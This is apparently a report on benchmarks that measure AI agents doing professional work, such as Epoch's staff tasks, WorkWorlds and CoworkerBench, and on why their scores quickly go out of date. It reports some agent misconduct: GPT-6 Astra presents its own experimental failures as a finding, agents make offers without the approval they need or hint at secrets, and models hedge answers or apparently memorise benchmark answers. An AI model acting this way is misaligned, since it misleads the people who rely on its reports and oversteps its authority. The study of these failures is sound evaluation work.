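Copying an article to the websites takes Ho about two hours of tedious clicking. Claude, working through a browser extension, could not copy the text all at once, so it read the document one screenshot at a time. Atlas got further, but the post contained invented footnotes, and at one point Atlas's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent it to more than ten thousand subscribers.

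This failure is probably the most out of date of the three. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models once struggled to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game they play by clicking on a screen, but six months later they won more than 90% of games at its basic difficulty.

Ho thought AI might well manage all three tasks by early 2029, but he did not expect to lose his job then. The tasks don't cover everything he does, and he would move on to whatever AI still did badly. For example, Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions. If AI wrote better questions, the hard part would then be following up on the guest's answers during the recording. Ho thinks this shift to new work can go on for a surprisingly long time, because people often discover what limits their work only when they run into it.

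Ho chose the tasks, wrote the prompts and judged the results, so his account is evidence only about his own work and his own skill with AI. But the method takes few resources, and he recommends that people in other exposed fields try it. A journalist at the newsletter Platformer built an agent that took assignments from an editor and wrote the journalist's usual section. *How much of my boss's job can AI do?* reports that this experiment went "pretty well" and describes a later one, in which the journalist gives Claude Fable 5 the bigger job of replacing the boss.

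### Eleven tasks at the standard for staff

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises a larger test that Epoch published in October 2026. The test used 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each of six models received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help. Graders used rubrics of what Epoch expects from its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that AI could take over the task.

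Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

The best models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse on open-ended work. For one design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but crammed so much information into a chart that readers would have struggled to follow it. Epoch's designer made a simple chart for the same task. Models with downloadable weights struggled even with the clearly defined work.

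In November, Epoch tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's index of general capability.

### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of a job

A rubric score is the share of listed items an agent completes, and some items are much harder than others. Hong and colleagues found that AI could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. An agent that completes all the easy items first may score 65% with most of the difficult work left to do.

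One missed item can also make the others worthless. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A clear summary and an accurate chart of that experiment might each earn credit, but a reader would still draw a false conclusion.

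The score doesn't measure how many hours the AI saves either. Suppose a research report has 20 items on its rubric and the AI meets 13 of them, or 65%. An employee who receives the report doesn't know which 13, so they have to check all 20 before they can fix the other seven. If one of the seven is the design of the experiment, they may have to rerun the experiment and rewrite the report.

The 11 tasks also cover only part of what Epoch's staff do, and the selection changes as AI improves. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates this step. If all tasks counted equally, a twelfth task with a perfect score would have raised the average from 65% to about 68%. Leaving out tasks that AI can do, as the Remote Labor Index did with writing, makes automation look further away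 than it is.

The standard is also strict because "rejected or revised" covers both a worthless report and one that needs ten minutes of corrections. Many of Ho's own first drafts would fail it too. Hong and colleagues accept that flawed output can still be helpful, but argue that an employer can hand over a task completely only when the work is good enough to use without a person checking and fixing it. AI's average score could therefore rise a long way before Epoch handed over a single task, and a few more points could then let it hand over several at once.

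### Technical and organisational difficulty

Epoch's agents worked alone on tasks that somebody had already defined. Much of the difficulty of a job comes from other people, because the worker has to find out who has the information, who has to approve a decision and who will be upset by it. *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) calls this organisational difficulty, and defines technical difficulty as what remains when the worker already has the goal, the information and the authority to act.

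One example is a human resources employee who has to determine the official start dates of a group of workers after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, some of whom contradict one another. Some of the information may be confidential, and a deadline may force the employee to decide whom to ask first. By contrast, an engineer with a complete specification may face a very hard problem but need no one else to solve it.

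Barres, Barton and colleagues checked 522 prominent benchmarks and found that 118 of them (23%) claimed to include any form of organisational difficulty. Those 118 usually represented authority as a written policy and information gathering as reconciling documents, and hardly any involved working with colleagues. This is partly because a test is harder to grade fairly when other people can change the situation halfway through. Leaving colleagues out also makes sense if the aim is to measure technical skill, but the resulting score is not a measure of how well AI would work inside a company.

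### Finding the right files

An employee often has to find the relevant documents before starting a task. Most benchmarks provide these documents. For example, the experts who wrote GDPval's tasks attached the reference files. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) measured how much this help affects AI performance.

Researchers rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real one. For each test, they fixed the version of the records, the date and the employee's position, which together determined what the agent could see and change, before introducing the task. Two experts with more than ten years in the industry turned events from the company's history into eight tasks, such as auditing a change of supplier. For every task, each expert also picked the files an agent would need, as a benchmark maker normally would. They typically picked nine files, but in four of the tasks the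 employee could see 775.

Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol then did the tasks both ways, in 192 attempts.

| | Files picked by an expert | Everything the employee can see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Criteria for which the agent read the necessary evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria met when the agent had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records read per attempt | 15.2 | 28.6 |

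Agents scored lower with all the files because they missed the evidence more often. Once they had read the evidence, they did about equally well in both conditions. Better search might therefore close most of the gap, even if the agents knew no more about drug manufacturing.

The 8.7-point gap is uncertain because it comes from eight tasks in one company, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points. The gap reversed on one task, where agents had to defend a validation study. They scored 13 points lower with the experts' files, although they found the evidence equally often.

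Scores also depended on which expert had picked the files. Switching from one expert's selection to the other's changed a task's pass rate by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest models. The picked files raised Grok 4.6's score by 12.8 points and the other two models' scores by 6 to 7, so a benchmark maker's choice of files can change the measured gap between two models.

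### Working among simulated colleagues

TheAgentCompany, the simulated software firm released in 2024, was the forerunner of tests in which agents work with colleagues. Agents work there as employees, with internal websites, code repositories and a chat system for messaging simulated coworkers, who mostly supply information the agent needs for a technical task. Hua and Lian note that each task creates or resets its own environment, so an agent's mistakes in one task do not affect the next.

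ORGWorld, an anonymous paper under review for the 2027 ICLR machine-learning conference, puts agents in simulated companies as coworkers. In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) compare it with their own benchmark. ORGWorld covers one occupation and does not use an AI judge. Its makers wrote the simulated colleagues' lines in advance, and these colleagues' interests never conflict with the agent's. Prepared lines keep the test the same for every agent but may not fit when an agent does something unexpected.

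CoworkerBench, which Mercor released in November 2026, uses language models to play an AI agent's colleagues. It has 100 tasks in 60 occupations, with 482 colleagues in total, about five per task. Each colleague has a role, goals and some authority. The agent starts the day with a position, an email address and a folder of the material a new employee would get. Work reaches it through email, chat and the calendar, instead of as an assignment given at the start.

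Barres and colleagues let the agent act freely but control when everyone else does:

- A colleague acts only when the agent sends or changes something that reaches them, or when the script for the day calls on them.
- Each turn by the agent takes 30 seconds of simulated time, whichever model is running, so a slow model doesn't miss more deadlines than a fast one.
- Software addresses and delivers the colleagues' messages, so a message can't go astray because a model made a mistake with the email program.
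- After each run, the researchers discard it if the scripted events did not happen as written.

An AI judge then evaluates 566 checks, each for one thing the agent must or must not do. The agent passes a task only if it passes every check for that task.

In one task, the agent acts as the programming director of a television station. A network broadcast displaces a local show, so the agent has to update the listings, pass on the new schedule and keep colleagues informed. An advertiser had bought time in the displaced show, and the agent may not offer the advertiser another slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. The agent could have learned this rule from the advertiser's contract in its files.

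GPT-6.2 Astra attempted this task three times and passed all the checks once. In the other two runs, it offered the advertiser a slot without approval. In one of those, it then tried to withdraw the offer, but the judge still failed the run because the advertiser had already received the email.

### What the agents did well and badly

GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning effort was the best of the 20 configurations that Barres and colleagues tested, passing 68.2% of tasks on a single attempt. On the 94 tasks with three graded attempts, it passed 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% every time. If it had the same 68.2% chance of passing every task, it would have passed 97% at least once and 32% every time. Astra therefore handles about half the tasks reliably, never passes about a sixth, and has mixed results on the remaining third. In half of the tasks with mixed results, the agent did something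 it was not supposed to do in at least one failed attempt.

The researchers classed a check as technical if the agent could pass it alone with what it had, and as organisational if it depended on the agent's relationship to other people. Agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organisational ones, and all 20 configurations did worse on the organisational checks. The table separately shows the organisational checks on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a colleague's secret.

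| Kind of check | Number of checks | Average pass rate of the eleven models | Three strongest configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 238 | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| Organisational, other than discretion and fairness | 254 | 76.3% | 89.2% |
| Organisational, on discretion and fairness | 74 | 61.3% | 74.1% |

Averaging the last two rows, weighted by number of checks, gives about 73% instead of 69.7%, so Barres and colleagues presumably calculated the overall figure differently. The gap between technical and organisational checks is large either way.

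Agents most often failed on discretion by hinting at a secret while refusing to share it. This accounted for 20% of the failures on discretion and fairness, and 29% among the three strongest configurations.

Giving the models more time to reason reduced failures to do something required by 30%, from 17.9 to 12.5 per 100 checks. Failures to avoid something forbidden fell by only 10%, from 27.9 to 25.1. Extra reasoning seems to help agents finish their assigned tasks more than it helps them notice that a decision belongs to somebody else.

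General ability was also a poor guide to which models keep confidences. Across 15 models, the correlation between Epoch's capability index and the pass rate was 0.30 on checks about confidences and 0.87 on all other checks. If that holds up, more capable models will not necessarily keep confidences more reliably. But only 36 checks concern confidences, and the researchers had kept only tasks that at least one of four particular models had failed. When they excluded those four models and two newer versions of them, the difference between the two correlations was no longer statistically significant.

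### Problems with invented colleagues

Simulated colleagues may not behave like real ones. Barres et al. warn that theirs may be more cooperative or patient than people. A real sales manager might be on holiday, take offence or give a vague answer that people later remember differently.

Barres et al. tested whether agents' scores depend on which model plays their simulated colleagues. Three agents did 30 tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3.1 or GPT-6.2 Astra playing the colleagues, and no agent's pass rate changed significantly. But all three models may differ from people in the same ways, and testing that would require real people to play some of the colleagues.

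The simulated colleagues also coordinate with one another only through the agent or the script. At a station with real staff, the sales manager might hear about the offer from a coworker and stop it. An agent could therefore get into more trouble in the simulation than in a real office, where colleagues catch each other's mistakes. It could also get into less trouble, because the simulated colleagues don't gossip about a secret it has let slip.

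### Who decides what counts as right

A checker can compare a figure in a spreadsheet with the correct one, but there is no correct answer to compare against when judging whether a director should have waited for the sales manager. Barres and colleagues tried to make each check fair by requiring that the agent could have learned the rule from something in its environment. For each task, they also wrote a correct example run that passes every check and about seven deliberately wrong runs, each of which has to fail the checks written for it.

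They then asked five AI models to read 446 runs without seeing the checks and say whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the runs that had failed. In the advertiser task, two runs included an unapproved offer, and the models judged them to be handled well in all 30 readings. Claude Fable 5.2 noticed the offer but reasoned that scheduling the slot was up to the director.

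One explanation is that AI models share a blind spot about authority, so an AI judge without detailed checks would miss the same mistakes that agents make. Another is that the checks are too strict, and a sensible colleague would have let the offer pass. Human reviews mostly support the checks. A quality-control team rated individual checks 562 times and called them fair 501 times (89%), and the researchers revised the tasks afterwards. People were less sure about the checks on keeping confidences, where the agents did badly. Reviewers and the AI judge agreed 81.7% of the time on these checks, compared with 93.6% on the rest.

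The rules also vary between workplaces. At a small station, a programming director might routinely make such offers, and the sales manager might be annoyed if the director didn't. CoworkerBench measures whether an agent follows the simulated firms' rules, which it can look up, but many real firms never write their rules down.

### How well people do on the same days

Fifty-four professionals took the agent's place to test the tasks and provide a comparison. Working alone, they met 39.6% of the checks and passed every check on 6.2% of their workdays. With an AI assistant, the share of checks they met rose by about 20 percentage points.

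These results don't mean that professionals are worse at their jobs than AI, because the participants were new to the company and worked against a clock that ran eight times faster than real time. Reading a long handbook took a person a large part of the simulated morning, while an agent could do it in a single turn of 30 simulated seconds. Participants explained 286 checks they had missed, and said that in their own job they would have met, or probably would have met, 204 of them (71%).

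Barres and colleagues compared people and agents on 27 tasks.

| Kind of check | Lead of the average agent over the professionals |
|---|---|
| Technical | 26 points |
| Organisational, other than discretion and fairness | 21 points |
| Discretion and fairness | 1 point (95% interval from −11 to 15) |

The agents did not lead on discretion, which is the most informative result because the conditions favoured them on all three kinds of check. Rushing people through a handbook makes them miss deadlines, but it may have less effect on whether they reveal a secret. Without the rush, professionals might well beat the average agent on discretion. The professionals also had the AI assistant on 126 of the 186 workdays, so the comparison is partly between AI working alone and AI working with a person.

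A fairer comparison would have people who had spent months at a company do a normal day's work there, graded with the same checks. Epoch comes closer by using the standard it sets for its own staff. But its models had a new employee's context and one attempt, whereas a new employee has months to learn what the organisation wants.

### Cost, confidentiality and small samples

These tests take a lot of work. For CoworkerBench, AI agents wrote 3,354 candidate tasks, and an automatic filter passed 510 to the researchers, who accepted 100 after revising the most promising for at least two weeks. Outside reviewers and a quality-control team then read the tasks and the agents' runs. As with GDPx, keeping only tasks that a model had failed probably lowers the scores. The final results come from 6,000 simulated workdays, which is affordable partly because a cheap model plays the colleagues and grades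 the checks.

CoworkerBench has 94 tasks across 60 occupations, or fewer than two per occupation. Even with all 94 tasks, the 95% interval around Astra's 50.0% runs from 40.4% to 59.6%. Measuring each occupation that precisely would take about 5,600 tasks (60 × 94). CoworkerBench can therefore support a claim about agents in offices generally, but not about agents doing the work of auditors or customer service staff.

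Epoch's test gives models one attempt at each of 11 tasks. If models are as inconsistent on it as Astra was in CoworkerBench, a second attempt could produce noticeably different scores. Epoch is also an unusual employer, a research organisation that studies AI, so its results may not apply to a hospital or an insurance company.

Other employers could run the same kind of test, but their work often contains secrets. The company behind WorkWorlds donated its records, and Hua and Lian removed identifying details and rewrote the material so that no record matched a real product, filing or person. Rewriting protects people, but it may also remove some of the mess that makes real files hard to use. An employer that tests AI on its own unaltered files avoids this problem, but outsiders can't check the tasks or the grading. Mercor published the tasks and code for CoworkerBench, so outsiders can check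 that test.

### Duties that last longer than a day

Most of the consequences of a day's work come after the day is over. In the advertiser task, the judge can record that the agent made an unapproved offer, but the simulation ends before the station has to decide whether to honour it and before the advertiser decides whether to believe the next offer.

Trust between colleagues also grows over time. A sales manager may let a director who has worked there for ten years offer slots without asking, but insist on approving every email from a newcomer. Each CoworkerBench task covers a single day, so whether an agent keeps or leaks a secret does not change how much the manager trusts it afterwards. Researchers could test how trust changes by running the same simulated organisation for several months, but this would cost much more.

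A longer simulation would still not settle who is accountable. The station can warn or dismiss a director who makes an unauthorised promise, and a lawyer or doctor who does something comparable can lose their licence. An agent has no salary or licence to lose, so someone at the station, such as the sales manager or whoever gave the agent the position, has to answer for its promises. An employer may therefore keep a person in a job even if an agent passes every check, because customers, insurers or regulators want someone who can be held responsible. The value of having that person depends on the law and the people involved, and scoring the agent's work does not measure it.

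## How quickly scores go out of date

By mid-June 2026, HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, an article for human resources managers, had reported that the best AI agents completed less than 5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The figure was correct when the article appeared. By 6 July, when the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered the index, the best score was 16%, and by late October it was 21%. A reader who took the article's figure as current in late October would have underestimated the best score by a factor of at least four.

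### Best scores from launch to late 2026

| Benchmark | Date | Best score | Model | Version and measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | September 2025 | 47.6% | Claude Opus 4.1 | 220 public tasks, win-or-tie rate, human graders |
| GDPval | February 2026 | 74.1% | GPT-5.2 Pro | Win-or-tie rate, human graders |
| GDPval | November 2026 | 88.3% | Claude Opus 5.5 | Mercor's own run: 213 tasks, average mark from an AI judge |
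| APEX-Agents | January 2026 | 24.0% | Gemini 3 Flash | Original version, Pass@1 |
| APEX-Agents | February 2026 | 30% | Claude Opus 4.6 | Original version, Pass@1 |
| APEX-Agents | By early June 2026 | 49.6% | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Original version, Pass@1 |
| APEX-Agents | September 2026 | 68.6% | Claude Fable 5.1 | Version 1.1, Pass@1 |
| APEX-Agents | November 2026 | 84.2% | Gemini 4 Carbon | Version 1.1, Pass@1 |
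| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | 2.5% | Manus | 240 projects, automation rate |
| Remote Labor Index | February 2026 | 4.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 | Same |
| Remote Labor Index | July 2026 | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 | Same, with new tools and larger budgets |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2026 | 21.3% | Claude Opus 5.5 | Same projects |

The Remote Labor Index has the most consistent series, because people still grade the same 240 projects. Its October figure comes from the leaderboard of Scale Labs, the part of Scale AI that runs the grading, and corresponds to 51 projects. GPT-6 Astra completed 50.

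Fable 5's July score first appeared as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, graders had evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 had passed 35 of them, so its score would have been 14.6% if it had failed the other 22. Its final score was 15.8%, or 38 projects out of 240, so it passed about three of those 22.

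The last GDPval score is on a different scale from the first two. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* explains that the company leaves out seven public tasks that end in video or archive files, has Gemini 3 Flash grade the rest, and averages the grades. OpenAI's figure is a win-or-tie rate from human graders, so the rise from 74% to 88% doesn't measure progress.

A third version of GDPval, from Artificial Analysis (2026), uses a chess-style rating based on comparisons between models. Fable 5 scored 1932 in June. As Brand and Burnham point out, the comparisons include no professional's work, so the rating can't be converted into a win-or-tie rate. In OpenAI's results, GPT-5.2 Pro has a win-or-tie rate of 74%, but Epoch AI shows only clear wins by default, which gives it 60%.

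The first three APEX-Agents scores come from the original version and the last two from version 1.1, so the two groups can't be compared with each other. The average also doesn't show how much scores differ between professions. On Mercor's page for the benchmark, the best score is 95.3% in consulting, 86.9% in banking and 76.7% in law. In January, consulting's best score was the lowest of the three, at 22.7%. The benchmark has 80 consulting tasks, so a better model could gain only about four more.

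### Why the scores changed

The clearest evidence that models have improved comes from testing two of them on the same version of a benchmark with the same scaffold. On APEX-Agents 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 80.1%. On the Remote Labor Index, Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects and Fable 5 completed 38 with the same tools, although Fable 5 had a larger budget.

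The best score on the index rose from 4.2% with Opus 4.6 to 8.3% with Opus 4.8, but part of that gain could come from the scaffold. The Center for AI Safety introduced new tools between the two tests and did not publish a score for Opus 4.6 with them.

Training on similar tasks can raise a score without a new model. In June, Mercor (2026) reported that Trajectory Labs had used a new training method on APEX-Agents to raise the pass rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, from 5% to 25%. A 25% pass rate would have been the best score in January. The model may have improved at professional work in general, or mainly at the kind of question in this benchmark.

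New tasks of the same type help to tell these apart. Mercor has written 50 for SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI abandoned because of flawed tests and memorised answers. The table gives four of the five best models on the new tasks. (Fable 5's two scores are too far apart for the second to include the old tasks.)

| Model | Original 500 tasks | 50 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
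| Claude Fable 5 | 95.9% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.5% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.8% | 78.7% |

Only the two Claude models did worse on the new tasks, and their lead disappeared. If the new tasks were simply harder, all four models should have done worse, so the Claude models had probably learned something specific to the old tasks. This evidence is only suggestive, because with 50 tasks each score could be off by about ten points through chance. Mercor also sells training data, and its tasks might be more familiar to a model trained on that data.

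All the models listed for GDPval scored lower on Mercor's 132 new tasks, so the new tasks are probably harder, but some models dropped more than others. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 85.9% to 76.4%, while Fable 5.1 fell from 86.6% to 68.7%. Fable led Argon by less than a point on GDPval but trailed it by almost eight points on the new tasks.

Revising a benchmark can also change its scores, as Bennett and colleagues report for APEX-Agents 1.1. The summer record has gaps because Mercor removed or withheld scores for models that hedged their answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score of 49.6% dates from before Mercor discovered the hedging and may include some credit for hedged answers.

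The same model name can refer to different systems. According to Mercor's *Model releases*, Fable 5 launched with a 20-point lead on APEX-SWE, the company's software benchmark. After Anthropic re-released the model, it scored 54.8%, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8.

Benchmark makers can also hold an average down by removing tasks that AI has mastered, as Epoch AI did with its chart-making task. Suppose AI scores 100% on two of a test's ten tasks and 60% on the other eight, for an average of 68%. The makers replace the two solved tasks with harder ones, and a year later AI scores 65% on the eight old tasks and 40% on the two new ones. The published average falls to 60%, even though AI improved on every task that stayed in the test.

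### Tests that decay

A test that relies on the live web can change even if nobody edits it, and more than half of GDPval's tasks require research on the live web. Brand and Burnham checked the links in the public tasks in February 2026 and found two tasks that relied on pages that no longer worked. They expected the number to grow. A model may fail such a task because it cannot get information that the professional could read in 2025.

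Broken links lower the score, but about 5% of the tasks (roughly 11 of the 220) raise it because they assume a date that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come. The professional had to forecast it, whereas a model with web access can look up what happened. If hindsight turned all 11 from losses into wins, the win-or-tie rate would rise by five points with no improvement in the model. The size of both effects changes over time.

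The Remote Labor Index has a related problem, because some of the professionals' finished work is online. Its makers block the known addresses, but Brand and Burnham note that archives and other sites may hold copies. APEX-Agents avoids these problems by giving agents no web access, but this means it can't test whether an agent can find current information, which many jobs require.

Exposure scores also go out of date because the list of tasks they are based on changes. Lund and colleagues counted twelve quarterly updates to O*NET since 2023, in which the database's editors added, dropped and re-rated tasks. A score from 2023 is therefore based on an old task list as well as an old AI model.

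### Old numbers still in circulation

In the HCAMag article, Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher who worked on the Remote Labor Index, said that scores were still below 5% after six months and that she didn't expect "a rapid jump". She described the published results accurately, but Anthropic released Fable 5 the same month.

Sehwag also advised employers to base decisions on what AI has been shown to do, not on projections. That is sensible for a firm deciding whether to let an agent send work to clients this week. It is less useful for decisions that take years to have an effect, such as cutting a training programme or choosing a degree, because the evidence will be out of date by then.

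In August 2026, the United Nations University article *Beyond the Hype* still stated that "today's AI agents" fail at 97% of remote work tasks. This was a fair summary of the launch results, but by then the best agent was failing at 84%. The article gave no date beside "today's", so readers had no reason to doubt the older figure.

Even websites that track scores can contain outdated text. In July, Scale AI's leaderboard for the index listed Fable 5 at 15.8% on a page that still described automation as "Near Zero". In mid-November, Epoch AI's entry on the benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues still put current scores in the low single digits. At the end of November, its entry on *APEX-Agents* still described the original 480 tasks, almost three months after Mercor had moved to 240. The people who run these sites probably update the numbers more often than the descriptions.

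The oldest figures have the most influence on policy. Cohere Labs' *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund, the OECD, the European Parliament and proposals in the US Senate have all cited the 2023 exposure study by Eloundou and colleagues. Lund and colleagues found that this kind of policy work rarely uses newer methods and keeps returning to the 2023 scores. On Epoch AI's general capability index, the best models in mid-2026 scored 26% higher than the GPT-4 in that study.

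Old scores can still work for a study that only sorts occupations into more and less exposed groups, if the order has stayed about the same. Lund and colleagues describe one by Klein Teeselink and Carey, who sorted job advertisements in 39 countries by the 2023 scores and found a 6.1% fall in postings for highly exposed occupations. Such a study probably understates the difference between the groups if some occupations in its "unexposed" group have since become exposed.

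Claims about how much work is exposed need current scores. A 2023 estimate put the share of American workers with some exposed tasks at 80%, but a legislator in 2026 can't use that figure to decide how many workers to plan for.

### What low and saturated scores can't show

The Remote Labor Index gives no partial credit, so its automation rate can stay almost flat while the work improves. In one project, a client wants an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, according to the Center for AI Safety, but it scored zero because the prongs holding the stone still looked amateurish and the client would not have accepted it.

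The index's chess-style ratings had been rising steadily while the automation rate stayed near zero, so readers who looked only at the automation rate would have missed the best sign that it might soon rise. A low score shows that particular systems, with particular tools, did not meet the standard on a certain date. It does not show how close they came or whether someone with better tools would have succeeded.

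A score near 100% has the opposite weakness, because it can't show how well a model would do on harder tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, a revised version of the programming benchmark, the three best models scored 99.4%, 99.2% and 99.1% in October. The margins of error are larger than the gaps, so the test can no longer rank them. According to Mercor, Opus 5.5 scores 98.2% on SWE-bench Verified but only 20.0% on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a complete program from its documentation and a working copy, without the source code.

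Opus 5.5's score of 98.2% is suspicious. OpenAI's audit found about 82 of the 500 tasks flawed, mostly because of unstated requirements. Opus 5.5 failed only about nine tasks, so it must have passed at least 73 of the flawed ones. It may have passed some of those by guessing well, but passing so many suggests that it had seen the answers.

In legal work, the choice of test can matter more than the choice of model. Gemini 4 Argon has the best score on both the law tasks in APEX-Agents, at 76.7%, and Harvey LAB, at 27.4%. Most of the APEX-Agents tasks end in a short answer. Harvey LAB has 1,749 tasks in 24 areas of law that end in documents such as memos and contracts, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Depending on which score they saw, a reader might conclude that AI can do most of a lawyer's work or little of it.

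Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with full marks on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index would not automate whole professions. People would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers had begun to do. Harder benchmarks can make it possible to tell models apart again, but they take more effort to make than they used to. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a speaker recalls that it was once almost too easy to create a test on which models started at zero.

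### Ways to keep scores current

The easiest improvement is to publish the date, model, scaffold, benchmark version, grader and measure with every score. Mercor goes further in APEX-Agents 1.1 by fixing the exact copies of the software that each task runs on, and it warns that results with another revision of the agent may not be comparable. Fixing the software makes it possible to repeat a test, but labels don't help if people copy the score without them. People often repeated Eloundou and colleagues' results without the limits they had stated.

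Scheduled re-runs would show how quickly scores are changing, and re-running an old model would show how much of the change comes from the benchmark rather than from better models. If Gemini 3 Flash took APEX-Agents 1.1 and scored 40% instead of its original 24%, the extra 16 points would come from the revision. Repeating GDPval each year with one unchanged model would measure the effect of dead links and past forecasts. Re-runs are expensive when people do the grading, and old models can become unavailable when developers retire them. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge ranked models almost correctly even though it passed too much work, so it could check rankings between occasional rounds of human grading.

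Private tasks make it harder to train models on the answers, but they need strict handling. The Remote Labor Index has 230 private projects and 10 public ones, and Scale AI says that it calculates scores from the private ones. However, the published scores appear to include the public projects too, because one score of 21.25% is exactly 51 out of 240, and no whole number of projects out of 230 gives that figure. The public projects could add at most about four points to a score, which is more than most models tested before July scored in total.

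Keeping tasks secret also conflicts with re-running tests, because an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's service has to send the developer the tasks. Scale Labs therefore says that a model can appear on its leaderboards only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. Applied strictly, that rule would prevent repeated tests of one developer's models on the same tasks. Benchmark makers could hold back a few sets of tasks and release one at a time, but the sets would have to be equally hard, and only repeated testing could establish that.

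The June forecast would have been more cautious if it had reported a rate of change with a margin of error. The best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen from 6 projects to 10, a factor of 1.7. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for that factor is 0.6 to 4.5. The data were therefore compatible with both a decline and a fourfold increase, so they couldn't establish a plateau. The best score rose from 6 projects in October 2025 to 51 a year later, which is 8.5 times as many, with an interval of about 3.7 to 19. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the six projects at the start. The index publishes no confidence interval for its automation rate.

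A percentage can't keep multiplying by 8.5, so a forecast has to use something like the odds, the number of passes for each failure. The odds rose about 10.5 times in a year, from 6 passes and 234 failures in October 2025 to 51 passes and 189 failures in October 2026. The same rise over another year would take the best score to 74%, with an interval from 51% to 89%. That interval covers only the uncertainty from the limited number of projects. The forecast assumes that the pace holds, as does the MIT FutureTech projection for 2030, and the 2025 and 2026 scores came from agents with different tools and budgets.
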